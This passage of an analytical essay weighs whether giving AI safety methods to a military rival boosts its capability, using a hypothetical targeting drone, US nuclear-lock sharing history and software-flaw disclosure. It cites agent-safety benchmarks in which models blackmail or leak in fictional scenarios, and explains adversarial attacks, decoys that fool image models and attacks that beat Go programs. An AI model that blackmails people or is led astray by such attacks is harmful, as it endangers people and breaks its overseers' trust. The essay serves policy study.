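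*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. Models that scored higher on two exam-style tests of general knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But they tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and their knowledge scores had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers added newer models, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain these changes.

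Their study also shows that small samples can mislead. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to conflict when measured on seven models, with a correlation of −64 per cent, but the correlation was 2 per cent across 18 models. When the researchers drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 50 per cent, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is more reliable, but eight of them are different sizes of a single model, Qwen1.5, so the sample amounts to fewer than 26 independent cases.

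One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, resembles the problem of telling tanks from trucks. Models read records of what an agent did and judge whether each was unsafe. The share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 16 per cent with their MMLU scores. A measure that also counted the unsafe records they caught had a correlation of 71 per cent. On this evidence, leaving harmless cases alone depends less on general ability than distinguishing them from unsafe ones. But a model could get a perfect score on the first measure by calling every record harmless, just as a drone that never fired would spare every truck.

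### Accuracy, consistency and time horizons

These studies all compare scores across models, whereas Rabanser and colleagues followed accuracy and reliability over time. They found that success rates rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on customer-service tasks, where an agent works with a fixed set of tools, and barely visible on open-ended research tasks that require the web.

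How much this shows depends on how the paper scores reliability. To measure consistency, each task is run five times, and the score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The measure is designed to be independent of accuracy, so it need not rise when agents get better at their tasks. Some robustness scores also had little room to improve because they were already close to the maximum. But a third of the overall reliability score is a Brier score, which tends to improve with accuracy, so the finding is more convincing because overall reliability still rose so little.

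Equally capable agents can differ in reliability. If two agents each succeed at 60 per cent of their tasks, users can work around one that always fails at the same tasks, but not one that fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly reliable, but note that current agents are far from perfect. However, they also expect reliability measurements to speed up the development of more capable agents, because developers need to know where and why their agents fail.

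METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a more recent comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve for each agent that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. Two agents might both have a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, while one has an 80 per cent horizon of 40 minutes and the other 10 minutes. They would look equally capable by the first measure, but a user who needs dependable work would much prefer the agent with the longer 80 per cent horizon.

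A horizon also doesn't show whether an agent fails consistently on certain tasks or occasionally on all of them. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The gap between the horizons shows that success half the time is a poor guide to dependable success. It is much weaker evidence that reliability is falling behind, because METR finds very similar trends in both horizons. Measurement error may account for part of the gap. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions that errors in the estimated task lengths probably push the 80 per cent figures down and, for the most capable models, push the 50 per cent figures up. By one estimate, correcting for these errors would cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30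 per cent, but the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

Even 80 per cent reliability is far below what a weapon needs. A limit of 2 mistaken trucks in 100 requires 98 per cent reliability on trucks. METR does not publish a 99 per cent time horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### From a correlation to the effect of a gift

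A government considering giving a method to a rival needs to know how that method would affect a model the rival has. This effect can be quite different from a correlation across models.

A correlation between safety and capability across models does not show how a particular safety technique will affect capability. Suppose 20 countries fly drones, and those whose drones detect more tanks also mistake fewer trucks for tanks, with a correlation of 0.9, probably because some countries have larger models and more training pictures. A neighbour then teaches one country to set a stricter detection threshold. Its drones now mistake 1 truck in 100 for a tank instead of 6, but they detect 80 tanks in 100 instead of 90. Based on the correlation, the neighbour would have expected them to detect more. A low correlation can be just as misleading. Calibration might be unrelated to detection across the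 20 countries, yet training on smoky pictures to improve calibration could well improve detection too.

A low correlation doesn't make a measure useful either, since random numbers are uncorrelated with capability too. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models evaluated. Another of the four benchmarks counts an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails, so an agent can be rated safe because it is incompetent.

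Chat and image benchmarks are not tests of weapons. ImageNet-A consists of still photographs, whereas a drone's camera films moving vehicles whose crews may be trying to hide. General capability also differs from military capability, so researchers studying weapons would have to replace the capability score with a measure of performance in battle.

The most direct way to find out what a method would do is to run an experiment. In the simplest version, engineers apply the method to one model and compare its results before and after. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant in this way to evaluate safety methods. This removes the differences between models, but it doesn't show what the rival would have achieved without being given the method.

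The giver could test how much the method would help a rival by hiring 20 teams of engineers who know only the open literature and giving them all the same drone model, pictures, computing power and six months to improve the model. Ten teams, chosen at random, would also receive the method. Independent testers would then run all 20 models on pictures that no team had seen, and count the tanks detected in clear weather and in smoke, and the trucks mistaken for tanks. They would have to compare tank detections at the same rate of mistaken trucks, because a rival can set the detection threshold wherever it likes. They would also record how soon each model met the requirements for field use.

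Suppose the original model finds 50 in 100 tanks in smoke. At a threshold that mistakes 2 in 100 trucks for tanks, the teams without the method find 75 tanks on average and the teams with it find 76. The method accounts for only 1 of the 26 extra tanks, so it passes this part of the test. If the teams with the method found 90, the giver would know that sharing it would give the recipient a better weapon. After this comparison, the testers should ask every team to build a second model, because a method that does little for the first drone may do more for the next.

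None of the studies described here ran this kind of experiment. It would be expensive, and it couldn't show whether the rival's commanders would use a safer drone more boldly. The hired engineers might also be better or worse than the rival's own, so the giver would benefit from repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger teams.

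## Nuclear locks and safety devices: when safety can be detached from design

Since the early 1960s, the United States has had devices that make a nuclear weapon harder to set off by accident or without permission, and it has had to decide whether to share them. An accident in another country's arsenal could start a war, so the United States had good reason to want other nuclear states to use such devices too. It shared an early kind with the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Decades later, it refused to share more advanced kinds with China and Pakistan, even though it was on better terms with them than it had been with the Soviet Union.

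### Coded locks and sensing devices

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962. In the first versions, an electromechanical switch interrupted the arming circuit, and the crew could close the switch only by entering a code from higher command. Technicians could add such a switch to existing weapons.

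It is easier to stop a thief from guessing a lock's code than from bypassing the lock. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the weapon disables itself after ten wrong tries, his chance of guessing it falls to one in 100,000. But he doesn't need the code if he can open the casing and join the wires on either side of the switch. To prevent this, designers put later locks deep inside the warhead, where anyone who tried to bypass them would probably ruin the weapon.

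An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until it has gone through the physical conditions of its intended flight. In a missile warhead, the device can measure acceleration and add it up over time. A missile that accelerates at five times the force of gravity for a minute reaches a speed of about 2,900 metres per second. A warhead that falls ten metres from a crane hits the ground at only 14 metres per second. A device set to close at 1,000 metres per second would close during the launch but not during the fall.

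An engineer can explain the early switch, or the principle of the sensing device, in a few minutes, and a competent listener can then build his own. The details reveal more about the weapon, since the setting of 1,000 metres per second shows that the missile must fly faster than that, and the layout of a buried lock shows which circuits matter and where they run. To help a rival fit a buried lock, an adviser would have to study the rival's warhead or describe his own.

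### Concepts, know-how and trust

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, builds a theory on this difference. A state can share a simple device by explaining the idea, because the receiver needs little more. A complex device that is integrated with the weapon also requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together rather than through documents. When scientists do this work on the inside of a warhead, they may reveal its design. Ding therefore expects states to share complex devices only where their scientists have already cooperated enough to trust one another to stay within limits. He tests this on four American decisions.

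| Possible recipient | Period | Devices in question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple, such as the early PAL | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld, though Pakistan received basic aid within a package of about $100 million |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange |

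Sharing the idea of coded switches with the Soviets required hardly any trust, because knowing that an arming circuit should contain one does not help anyone build a larger bomb, make a missile more accurate, or open an American lock. By the standard applied to the drone, this knowledge was almost completely separable from capability. The exchange with Russia was harder because scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories met to discuss how to protect warheads from accident and theft.

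### What China asked for and what it got

The Chinese case is the best documented from the inside. Hecker (2026) recalls the contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and championed these contacts, so he is not a neutral witness.

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

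By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on operating procedures to keep them safe. The warheads seemed to lack one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the high explosive accidentally goes off at any single point. They also apparently lacked insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by fire or impact.

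Neither one-point safety nor insensitive explosive can be added to a finished weapon. One-point safety depends on how the explosive and the nuclear material are arranged, and changing the explosive means redesigning the parts around it. China's scientists told their American visitors in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety, and they claim to have demonstrated insensitive explosive in a test in July 1996. But according to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose book Hecker summarises, a test in the week of the visit demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile. The series as a whole led to warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer. Teaching the Chinese scientists how to make a warhead one-point safe would therefore have taught them a good deal about how to make a modern one.

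Hecker recommended cooperation in four areas, including nuclear weapons safety. The State Department at first limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards for nuclear material, and officials from six agencies and departments supervised it. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, which showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. A state can learn to weigh and record its plutonium, and to notice when some is missing, without learning anything about warheads.

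This separated safety from design, but it left out what the weapon designers cared about most. Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The others had little professional reason to want the help that the Americans could most safely give. Hecker believes this help still improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. But he admits that the Americans lost their direct contact with the weapons complex, and he isn't sure how much it adopted.

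The programme ended after the Cox Report of 1999, a congressional investigation best known for its claims about stolen warhead designs and its findings on rockets. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) recounts that the investigators alleged China was using the exchanges to gather intelligence, and that the Chinese weapons laboratories then broke off contact. A Chinese general later offered to resume if Washington stated in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial.

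When Stanford University started new workshops with Chinese nuclear experts in 2014, the organisers kept mostly to analysing threats, such as a terrorist attack with radioactive material, and to deciding what a security system must be able to do. This largely avoided the risk of accidentally passing on American technology. Brandt and Hecker add that China could by then build whatever technical systems it found essential, so there was little point in showing it how to build them. Even such limited contact is now rare. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held unofficial talks near Beijing in July 2026, and NTI (2026) reports that rivalry between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

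### What people carry home

Tacit knowledge is valuable to a rival for the same reason that it is a barrier to sharing. Hecker thinks that China was less interested in particular facts about American weapons than in how the United States built and ran its laboratories. Those methods can remain useful after the facts go out of date.

His best evidence is what Chinese scientists brought back from years in American institutions. They learned to take computer models of physical processes seriously, to check that the programs were correct and matched reality, and to plan experiments around them. They also became more disciplined experimenters. Much of this is assurance knowledge, since a country that no longer tests its weapons needs it to be confident they work. It also made the Chinese weapons academy a better laboratory. The scientists mostly learned it through study and research abroad rather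 than through the safeguards programme, so limiting that programme to nuclear material would not have stopped them from learning it.

According to Hecker, the academy regards the loss of tacit knowledge from one generation to the next as its greatest long-term weakness now that it can't test. Partly for this reason, it set up its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. A foreign laboratory will not get this know-how from a document if the laboratory that has it struggles to pass it on to its own recruits.

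### Yes, no, and nothing more

American scientists found a way to help with a weapon's design without describing a design themselves. In "negative guidance", the receiver explains what it is doing or planning, and the giver indicates only whether the receiver is on the right track. The practice became known through American help to France.

Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed the American help to France in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, after interviewing more than 100 former officials. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary by the historian William Burr, confirms much of his account and adds to it. In 1970, President Nixon decided to assist the French missile programme and to advise France on procedures for handling nuclear weapons safely. Officials in Washington argued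 over the missile help but found the safety advice less contentious. Neither covered the warhead, because the Atomic Energy Act restricted the transfer of weapons design information.

In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for negative guidance on the trigger of the French warhead to help with a new generation of weapons, rather than to prevent accidents. The documents don't show when the Americans first gave such guidance. In 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, was still telling the French that the Act was an obstacle to even this indirect help. Formal decisions may not have mattered much. Ullman's interviewees told him they had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists said to French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they were allowed to talk.

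Ullman thought the cooperation had "almost certainly" broken the law, though he wrote that most of it had avoided weapon design. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the American government insisted everything had been consistent with the Act. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French defence researcher Bruno Tertrais describes negative guidance as a way to avoid breaking American law. He suggests that Washington may have violated the spirit of the law on some issues, and occasionally the letter. A 1985 agreement brought the cooperation into line with the law.

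Even short answers can be very valuable. Suppose a laboratory has eight equally promising designs, only one of which works. If it tests them one by one, it will need 4.5 tests on average to find the right one. If a foreign expert will answer yes-or-no questions, the laboratory can identify the right design with three questions, each halving the number of candidates, and then needs only one test to confirm it. An expert who comments only on one proposed design at a time reveals less, but each rejection still saves a test. China carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests in its history, so it would have valued every test it could skip.

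Ding's interviews show that American scientists also used negative guidance with their Russian counterparts. This was easier to defend there because the subject was the safety of weapons Russia already knew how to design. The Americans could tell the Russians that an idea for a safety device wouldn't work, and they didn't have to explain how American devices worked.

Negative guidance protects the giver's design better than it limits what the receiver learns. With France, it was mainly a way around legal restrictions. With Russia, it helped keep safety knowledge separate from design knowledge, but only because the Russian scientists were asking about safety. The method would not have stopped one of them from asking about yield, and an American's refusal to answer might have told him something.

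### What each side feared

The giver's particular fear about sharing advanced locks was that someone would use the information to defeat its own. If a rival knew exactly how an American lock sat inside a warhead, it would have a better idea of how to open a stolen weapon, or how to make one disable itself. It could not learn this from the bare concept of a PAL. (Some officials also worried that locks would encourage a state to keep its weapons at higher alert.)

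The United States and China each feared espionage by the other. After the Cox Report, an American panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence and concluded that China had obtained classified information about American warheads by spying, but had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. According to Hecker, nobody has proved the allegations of spying at Los Alamos. The Jeremiah panel also wanted the government to assess the laboratory contacts properly, because they might be valuable for safety.

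A country receiving help with weapons safety has at least as much to worry about as the country giving it, because it must reveal something about its weapons before a foreign expert can help. In 1990, five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. Three worked in intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew these three were not weapons scientists. In Hecker's view, the visits gave the United States an unprecedented look at China's nuclear establishment. China apparently thought the visits were worth that exposure, at least at the time. Pakistan was more suspicious, and its officials feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons in a crisis.

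### Other explanations

Four cases are too few to show that the technology decided the outcome. Russia in the 1990s differed from China and Pakistan in far more than the relationships between scientists. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and American officials were desperate to prevent the loss of warheads and nuclear material. Russia also had less to learn. It had inherited the results of 715 Soviet nuclear tests (the United States had conducted 1,054), and Hecker says that the two sides worked as peers. Russia's baseline, in the sense used for the drone, was so high that even careless disclosures by an American would have added little to its capability. That baseline alone could explain why the United States shared complex devices with Russia and not with China.

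Domestic politics mattered too. In the Chinese case, most of Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker complains that his laboratory lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists because of official supervision. If he is right, politics helped destroy the trust that Ding considers necessary for complex transfers, so the political explanation is hard to separate from Ding's.

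The legal explanation is weaker for China than for Pakistan. The NPT forbids helping non-nuclear-weapon states make nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China first tested in 1964, so on its face this ban did not cover PALs for China. Pakistan did not test until 1998, so the treaty was a serious obstacle in its case. The Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle in every case, but the French affair suggests that a determined president can work around a law and that later governments can adjust the rules.

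A recipient's own concerns can also limit what help it will accept. France accepted American help but wanted to protect its reputation for independence. When the help became public, its defence ministry stressed that French forces did not depend on "foreign technologies", according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Pakistan feared a hidden switch, which would have made an American lock unwelcome even if Washington had offered one.

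The best evidence for Ding comes from cases where a government gave a rival some kinds of help while withholding others. The United States taught China to account for nuclear material while withholding help with warhead safety, and it gave Pakistan basic aid but not complex devices. Politics and law can't easily explain these differences unless officials were themselves distinguishing between technologies, which is roughly what Ding claims. His point about trust has weaker support, because only Russia received complex devices.

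RAND takes a cautious lesson from the history of PALs, suggesting that Washington would be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting with China than pursuing technical cooperation. It also notes that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, which is a reason to start talking before either side needs anything from the other.

### An outside lock and a trained habit

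The closest AI counterpart of the early PAL is an authorisation lock outside the model. Suppose the rival's drone has a small separate computer that keeps the firing circuit open. To release the weapon, headquarters sends a message signed with a secret key. The computer checks the signature, the time and the drone's serial number, and then closes the circuit for an hour. The lock does not depend on how the model recognises tanks.

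Such a lock may be even easier to share than the early PAL was. The standard methods for signing messages are public, and their security depends on keeping the key secret rather than the method, so the giver could explain the whole procedure without making its own drones easier to hijack. It would still have to keep secret how it protects the lock from physical tampering, which is the same problem that arose with the buried lock.

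A drone's counterpart to the sensing device would let it fire only in conditions like those in which it passed its tests, such as daylight with visibility above three kilometres. A country could easily share this idea with a rival, but sharing its own settings would be harder, because the rival would learn from them when the country's drones can't fight.

Behaviour that developers train into a model is like the buried lock, because there is no separate part to describe. An image model might learn to give low scores to vehicles that are hard to make out, or a language model used for staff work might learn to refuse certain orders. To teach the rival to produce this behaviour, the giver would have to share examples, training methods and a good deal of judgement about what to do when training goes wrong. The rival's engineers could use much of that to build a better model. OpenAI's use of human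 feedback, for example, made GPT-3 both safer and more useful.

But a trained model, unlike a warhead, is a file that can be emailed. A giver could hand over a finished model with the safeguard already inside, and the rival could run it with little tacit knowledge. This would be a poor way to protect a military advantage, since the file would also contain the capability. The rival's engineers could also train the safeguard away, often with little effort, whereas tampering with a lock buried inside a warhead may destroy the weapon.

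Testing an image model is also far cheaper and faster than testing a nuclear weapon. A hint that spared China a nuclear test could have saved it months of work, but engineers can retrain and retest an image model within days, so they would often find the answer without a hint. They can also act on a hint almost at once, so a careless one may do damage before whoever gave it notices the mistake.

Locks are also less practical for drones. A government expects to release its nuclear weapons rarely or never, so it can accept a slow and difficult release process. Drones may fly hundreds of missions a week in areas where the enemy jams radio signals, and commanders who had to wait for a code each time would be tempted to leave the lock open.

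Most importantly, a PAL guards against use without permission. If the rival feared a mutinous officer or a stolen drone, giving it an authorisation lock would help. But the drone on the border road has permission to fire, and the danger is that its model mistakes trucks for tanks. Once headquarters had sent the code, the lock would let the drone attack all 12 trucks it had marked.

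## Robustness against deliberate deception and the loss of one's own countermeasures

The rival's engineers can make the model itself more robust so that an authorised drone doesn't mistake trucks for tanks. How much the giver loses from this work depends largely on whether the engineers are preparing the drone for bad conditions or for an opponent who tries to fool it.

### Weather and opponents

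Fog, a scratched lens or an unfamiliar kind of truck can make the drone fail by chance, but an opponent can try one disguise after another until something works. Suppose the drone misjudges 3 of every 100 scenes it encounters by chance. If an opponent learns which scenes it misjudges and can recreate one of them, the drone fails whenever he does so. Engineers preparing a drone for weather therefore try to improve its average performance in likely conditions, but to prepare it for deception they try to improve its performance in the worst conditions an opponent can create.

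Sharing work on robustness to weather mainly prevents accidents, though it also helps the rival's drones find tanks. Sharing work on robustness to deception harms the giver more, because it makes the giver's own decoys and camouflage less effective against the rival. It probably also gives the rival more that it would not otherwise have had, because Ren and colleagues found that better image models were no better at resisting adversarial attacks.

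### How an input misleads a model

DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, describes a stop sign that someone had altered. A person could still read it easily, but a self-driving car's model mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Such errors are possible because training rewards any pattern that helps a model tell things apart, including patterns that people never notice. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites research that attributes these errors to features that help classify ordinary pictures but are sensitive to small changes. Suppose the drone's model adds up 1,000 faint cues and marks a vehicle as a tank if the total exceeds 50. A truck scores 30. If someone makes many changes to the truck's appearance, each too small to look important to a person, and every cue rises by 0.03, the total rises to 60 and the drone marks the truck as a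 tank.

An attack developed on one model often works on another, because developers tend to train similar designs on similar pictures, and the models learn many of the same fragile cues. The giver can therefore develop a decoy by testing it on its own drone, without stealing the rival's model. A third country or an armed group might do the same with a public model. DARPA's *GARD*, a page on the agency's main programme against such deception, notes that attacks have come to need less and less knowledge of the target system.

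### Hardening a model and what it costs

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model while they train it:

1. They take a training picture with a known label.
2. They search for the change, within a set limit, that causes the model's largest error.
3. They adjust the model's parameters so that it labels the altered picture correctly.
4. They move on to other pictures and search again each time, because the model has changed in the meantime.

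They look for the parameters that minimise the largest error any permitted change to a training picture can cause, averaged over all the pictures. The model's robustness depends heavily on which changes they permit. A model trained against slight changes of colour may still fail when someone throws a net over a tank.

Certified defences add a mathematical guarantee. In one common version, the model classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and the copies vote on the answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, then no change smaller than *r* can alter the result:

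*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With 84 per cent of the vote, *r* is about σ, and with 98 per cent it is about 2σ. Adding more noise can enlarge the guarantee, but it also hides detail that the model needs. The method is also slow, which matters on a small drone. A decoy or a net usually changes the picture far more than the guarantee covers.

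Researchers showed in 2019 that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some kinds of data. Papers on hardened models usually omit how accurate the same model would have been without hardening, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked this out for 186 adversarially trained image models, comparing nearly all of them with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small images in 10 and 100 classes.

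| Pictures and limit on the attack | Hardened models | Right on ordinary pictures (%) | Right under attack (%) | Gap to ordinary models of similar design (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, limit on each colour value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each colour value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |

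The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an exact match for every ImageNet model. For about half of all the models, he had to use a related design. Excluding those models, the average gaps range from 4 to 14 points. Hardened ImageNet models have improved, from an average of 62.6 per cent on ordinary pictures for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024, the newest in the collection. But the most robust of them still gets only 62 per cent right under attack.

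Training a model against stronger attacks doesn't necessarily help. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82 per cent to 78 or 79 and raised accuracy under a standard set of attacks by less than half a percentage point.

Hardening might reduce the share of tanks the drone detects in clear weather from 90 in 100 to 82, and might also increase the share of trucks it mistakes for tanks from 6 in 100 to 8. The hardened drone would then attack more trucks than the old one as long as nobody was trying to fool it. A neighbour that feared only ordinary mistakes and helped harden the drone would have made its own decoys less effective and the border more dangerous.

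### A superhuman program and a weak opponent

The board game Go provides some of the best evidence on how long such defences last. KataGo, a freely available program, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy. The second program won more than 97 per cent of these games, although it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo then failed to protect from capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

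*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to the program's training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against this version, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on the ring attack. The extra training took 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence.

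Next, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh attacker beat the final version in 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of its computing power. The defence did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched eight times as far before each move, the same attacker won only 4 per cent of games. Finally, the researchers built a Go program on the Transformer design to test whether the fault lay in KataGo's older type of network. The original attacker beat it in 2.5 per cent of games, but won 78 per cent after further training.

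These results suggest that a general hardening method would help a rival less than its name implies, because the giver could look for new decoys. Knowledge of a particular decoy would help much more. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. If the giver showed the rival its decoy, it would spare the rival's engineers that search.

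Attacking a military system should be harder than attacking a Go program in one respect and easier in another. The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against the program they wanted to beat, whereas an army can rarely experiment on its rival's drone. It would have to rely on attacks carrying over from its own models, which can work poorly at first, as the 2.5 per cent figure shows. But Go ought to be easy to defend, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, while an army can use paint, nets, heat, smoke and plywood.

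### What is already public

A rival that wants to harden its drone can begin with American research. DARPA created the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) because existing defences protected only against particular attacks that their designers had specified in advance. The programme's researchers have published several of its products:

- Armory, a testbed in which researchers can pit defences against known attacks and change the scenario.
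- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. According to DARPA (2021), it covers attacks that deceive a model, corrupt its training data or extract information from it, as well as defences.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool models that detect objects.
- Training materials from Google Research, with examples of common approaches to building defences.

In MeriTalk's report on the programme, GARD's manager justified this openness by comparing it with cryptography, which improved because its researchers let people attack their methods. The comparison is only partly convincing, because decades of public attacks have left cryptographers with ciphers that nobody knows how to break, and researchers who work on image models have nothing similar yet. But the openness raises the rival's baseline, so a giver that explained ordinary adversarial training would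 add little to what the rival already knows.

The Pentagon presumably publishes less about how well attacks and defences work on real weapons. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA has passed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's chief AI office. A newer programme, SABER, is building a team to find weaknesses in American ground and air systems by attacking them. These systems could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme excludes language models and concentrates on models that recognise and classify things, like the drone's.

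The programme exists partly because the Pentagon doesn't know how serious the danger is. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. So a government that refuses to share hardening methods in order to keep its own decoys effective may be protecting decoys that would fail in the field.

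### The value of a decoy

Suppose the giver has a cheap decoy, a plywood shape with a painted pattern, and the rival's drone fires at it in 60 of 100 encounters. After the giver shares its hardening methods, the drone fires at the decoy in 20 of 100. Each shot at the decoy wastes one of the rival's missiles, so the giver seems to lose the benefit of 40 wasted missiles per 100 encounters.

This is the most it can lose. Let *q* be the chance that, without the gift, the decoy would still be secret and effective when war came. Assume that otherwise the rival would have hardened its drone by itself and reached the same figure of 20:

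Missiles wasted without the gift = 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*)

Missiles wasted with the gift = 20

Loss to the giver = 40*q*

| Chance that the decoy would have stayed secret and effective | Missiles wasted per 100 encounters without the gift | With the gift | Loss to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 24 | 20 | 4 |

If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the decoy each year, the decoy has a 70 per cent chance of remaining undiscovered after one year but only a 17 per cent chance after five. The expected loss is then 28 missiles per 100 encounters if war comes in one year and about 7 if it comes in five.

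The loss also shrinks if the giver can replace a decoy that no longer works. If the chance of finding an equally good one is *r*, with or without the gift, the loss becomes 40*q*(1 − *r*), which is 10 when the chances of secrecy and replacement are both 50%. The Go results suggest that *r* could be fairly high for an army that has captured one of the rival's drones.

The figure of 60 may also be wrong. A decoy that fools the drone 60 times in 100 on a test range might fool it only 25 times in 100 in a muddy field. If hardening reduced that to 20, the loss would be at most 5 in 100.

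Even a well-kept secret lasts only until the giver uses it. Once the rival's drones start firing missiles at plywood decoys, the rival will photograph the wreckage and retrain the model, perhaps within weeks. In a long war, sharing the secret would therefore deprive the giver mainly of its advantage in the opening weeks, though those weeks may matter most.

### Disclosing software flaws

The United States government has long made a similar choice about software. When an agency finds a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will usually repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Officials from several departments decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to a White House statement, they weigh the needs of defence against those of intelligence, law enforcement and operations, along with commercial interests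 and relations with other countries.

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, lists 39 software flaws that the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten were flaws from earlier years that officials had reconsidered. The giver can likewise keep its hardening methods now and share them later, but it can't take them back once it has shared them. The fuller figures go to Congress in a classified report, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, so outsiders can't tell what share of flaws the government keeps.

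Officials have to estimate something like *q*, the chance that a secret will last. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects that judging how likely others are to find a flaw takes substantial guesswork, and that most of the officials who make this judgement come from agencies that want to use flaws.

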